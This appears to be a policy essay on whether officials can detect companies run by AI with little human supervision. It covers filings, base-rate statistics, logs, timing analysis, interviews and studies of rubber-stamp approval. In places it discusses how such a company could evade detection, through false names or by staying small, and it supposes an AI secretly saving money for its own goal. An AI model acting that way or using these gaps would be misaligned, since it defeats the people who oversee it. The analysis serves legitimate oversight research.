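| Federal tax number application | A name | The IRS, partly against its own records | Nearly all | No | Yes, the name is false |
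| Federal ownership report | Names | FinCEN | Foreign companies registered in a US state | No | Yes, a false name or an empty list |
| Wyoming DAO filing | Names, and how far an algorithm manages the company | A filing office, mainly for completeness | Volunteers | Probably not | The company should dissolve |
| Tax return | Sums and a few names | Computers, and rarely an examiner | Nearly all | Hardly | Yes, nobody can sign honestly |
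| Bank records | Names and payments | Software and bank staff | Any with an account | Only if the payments change | Yes, the name is false |
| Securities registration | Names, careers, sums and a description of the business | SEC staff and the underwriter's lawyers | Mostly companies selling to the public | Yes, if she describes the business honestly | Yes, nobody can sign honestly |
| Officer certification and audit of controls | Sums, and how the company checks them | An outside auditor | Listed companies, with the full audit only for larger ones | Yes, if the auditor questions her well | Yes, nobody can certify honestly |
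| Delaware's draft AIC | AI management, and a log of actions | State officials | Volunteers | Yes, in the log | It must have a member |
| Proposed A-corp registry | Owners' names and agents' signed orders | Suppliers' software | AI-run companies | Not in the orders themselves | Yes, the name is false |

The filings that nearly every company has to make hardly change when an owner willingly stops supervising the AI and lets it direct the company. The filings that might change apply to companies that sell shares to the public or choose an unusual legal form.

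### Two shops with the same papers

Suppose Rosa and Helen own identical candle shops and use the same AI. Rosa studies every proposal it makes, while Helen signs whatever it gives her. This year the proposals were good, so Rosa accepted them all, and each shop made a $37,000 profit.

The two shops' tax returns are the same except for the names and addresses. Any test that uses only the amounts reported and the fact that a real owner signed must give both shops the same result, whether a clerk or a computer applies it.

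Helen's return is as likely to come from an AI-directed company as from a supervised one, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of one. An official who thought that 1 shop in 10,000 was AI-directed should still think so after reading it.

The argument is sound for Rosa and Helen, but it depends on assumptions that won't always hold:

- **The figures are the same.** In most years Rosa would reject something. Across thousands of shops, her kind of owner might end up with less unsold stock, but officials would need returns from known AI-directed shops to learn the pattern.
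- **The owner is real.** A company with no human owner has to use a false, stolen or hired name, which someone can check.
- **Each owner has one company.** Helen could sign for 200 shops, while Rosa could hardly supervise ten. A name on 200 companies is therefore some evidence of AI direction, although landlords and nominees also produce it.
- **The companies are otherwise alike.** AI-directed companies may more often be new, online and without staff. If so, an empty payroll would have a ratio above one.

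For ordinary filings, the ratio is probably a little above one across the economy. A few traits together might raise it further.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose officials find a much better indicator than any of these. In this invented example, 100 out of a million companies are AI-directed, and the indicator flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the others.

Suppose 100 out of a million companies are AI-directed, and the indicator flags 90 of them along with 49,995 of the others. Only about one in 560 flagged companies would then be AI-directed. If officials spent an hour on each flagged company, they would need about 25 people for a year to find the 90.

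The indicator's likelihood ratio is 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent), which would be useful for a common condition, but AI-directed companies are very rare in this example. For half of the flagged companies to be AI-directed, the indicator could flag only about 1 in 11,000 of the companies that are not. Adding a second, independent indicator of the same quality would raise the AI-directed share of flagged companies from 0.18 to about 3 percent. Real indicators would overlap, though, since a company with no payroll is also more likely to have a large computing bill.

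The same indicator would do far better if AI-directed companies became common:

| Share of companies that are AI-directed | AI-directed companies flagged | Other companies flagged | AI-directed share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 66.7% |

This table is probably too optimistic, because it keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. If 1 company in 100 were AI-directed, many supervised companies would presumably use AI heavily too. If the indicator flagged 30 percent of supervised companies, the last figure in that row would fall from 15.4 to 2.9 percent.

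### Logs, timing and interviews

Officials could look for better evidence outside the filings, at least for a company they already suspected. The computing bill wouldn't help much in telling Rosa's case from Helen's, because the AI does the same work before either of them signs.

Their conversations with the AI would help more, since only Rosa's would contain questions and objections. In February 2026 a federal judge let prosecutors use similar records. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that the FBI seized about 31 documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while searching his home under a warrant. In *United States v. Heppner*, the judge held that the rules protecting communications with lawyers and preparation for a lawsuit did not cover the documents (Rakoff, 2026). But a search warrant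 requires evidence of a crime, and it isn't a crime for Helen to let an AI choose her candles.

A bank or registry can also study how a visitor uses its website. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a web browser. Two detectors built to sort visitors into humans and bots misclassified 39.1 and 34.5 percent of these sessions as human. Detectors with a third category for AI agents correctly identified all of the sessions, even when the software replayed real people's mouse movements.

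They worked because browser-control software omits some of the signals a physical mouse produces. Like agent identifiers, these traces show that software filled in the form, but not who made the decision.

The timing of a company's actions might reveal more. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied a forum meant only for AI agents, many of which woke on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li measured how much the gaps between each agent's posts varied, on the theory that a human who prompts an agent disturbs its rhythm. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and 29.9 percent were unclear.

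A 44-hour outage of the forum gave this some support. Every agent then needed a person to reconnect it. In the first six hours after the forum reopened, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

Li's method requires knowing the schedule the software would otherwise follow. A shop orders wax when it runs low, so irregular orders are weak evidence of who placed them. Timing also can't distinguish a person who judges an order from one who merely clicks at odd hours.

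Questioning the people involved is slower, but it has exposed false records of human control. Several companies claimed to be foreign because their boards met abroad, but the High Court of Australia (2016) held that the boards only rubber-stamped decisions that a Mr Gould made in Australia. According to RSM, an accounting network, the trial judge had found that much of the paperwork was false and exaggerated the boards' control.

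So a determined investigation can succeed despite convincing minutes. But it can take years. The file numbers on the trial judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Hua Wang Bank Berhad v Commissioner of Taxation* (2014), show that the litigation began in 2010 and 2011, more than five years before the final ruling. The court was also able to identify a human as the real decision-maker, which would have been impossible if an AI had been in Gould's place.

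### Whether people who approve AI decisions judge them

Helen knows she isn't reading what she signs, but other owners may believe they are in charge. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's decision as their own without noticing.

The researchers who coined the term let people consult a chatbot while answering questions. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first study, those who opened the chatbot followed its advice about 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. People answered correctly about 46 percent of the time without help and 31 percent when the chatbot was wrong. Having access to the chatbot made them more confident whether it was right or wrong, so an owner in this position might honestly give an examiner the wrong answer.

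Other studies are closer to Helen's routine because they test people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people prompted at each step approved 40.3 percent of the overreaching actions they saw.

The worst result comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers rejected the one clearly dangerous command each received among ordinary requests for approval. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Still, a shop owner asked to approve 4,000 purchases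 a year would pass 50 requests within a week.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI also erodes the skills people need to supervise it. If so, a supervised company could become AI-directed without anyone deciding it should.

Better information helps people reject an AI agent's unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55 percent of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and about 24 percent when they saw a fuller account of what the agent had done. With the fuller account, they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86 percent instead of 92.

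The type of decision matters too. Anthropic found that its users reject only 3 percent of requests to approve a single action but 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes. An owner might therefore approve every purchase and still argue hard about next season's products. Such a company could well be human-supervised, even though its purchase log would look like Helen's.

A high rejection rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases whether the AI was fair or biased, so they overruled it often, but no more often when it was biased. In an American experiment with 528 people, those who worked with a severely biased AI chose job candidates with only slightly less bias than the AI did, according to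 HR Dive.

Some results are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that overreliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An owner who pays for every bad order may be more careful than a paid tester. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most experiments use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI at work.

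None of the experiments followed a company owner, but they suggest that supervision is a matter of degree. This makes approval records hard to interpret. If only 1 in 1,000 proposals from Rosa's AI deserves rejection, she has a 55 percent chance of approving 600 in a row even if she catches every bad one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing with an AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements. But Helen's AI could write her reasons for her. An auditor might learn more by planting ten absurd orders, as Anthropic planted its dangerous command, and counting how many she stopped. Even so, a supervisor with a 13.6 percent chance of catching each order would have a 23 percent chance of missing all ten, so the test might not distinguish a weak supervisor from Helen.

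### If authorities only need to catch misconduct

An optimist could accept all this and still argue that officials don't need to know who makes a company's decisions, because they can catch fraud, unpaid tax and dangerous products without noticing the AI. If they find something wrong, they can question a named person. And a company that grows enough to matter will deal with more banks, auditors, insurers and customers, any of which might ask how it works.

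This is a good reply for most of the harm a candle shop could do. If Helen's AI invents sales figures, the IRS can correct the tax and fine the company, and Helen has a reason to replace the AI. The reply is weaker if the AI is quietly saving for a goal of its own. Earning money lawfully isn't misconduct, so there may be nothing to catch until the AI spends the money, and Helen isn't checking the payments.

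If a company has no human owner, the false name on its tax application is itself misconduct, but officials still have to find it. Christina Chapman's laptop scheme, for example, used false names for three years.

Questioning owners is more promising, since Helen would probably admit that an AI runs her shop. Officials could interview owners at random, but if 1 company in 10,000 were AI-directed, officials would have a 37 percent chance of finding none in 10,000 interviews. Random interviews would be useful mainly for learning whether such companies had become common.

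An interview would also expose a stolen name, and perhaps a hired front. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each AI agent to an identified legal person who answers for it. This would make it easier to find the right person to question, if the agent was registered truthfully.

Growth may not expose a willing owner. With no outside shareholders, Helen's company could grow large without publishing accounts. A lender might discover that she can't explain the business but still make the loan because the profits are good enough.

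Growth would be riskier for an AI with no human owner, because each new lender or landlord might insist on meeting the owner. If the chance that one of them exposed the company were 10 percent each year, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 65 percent. Splitting up the business would keep each company small, but it might also mean hiring more people who could expose it.
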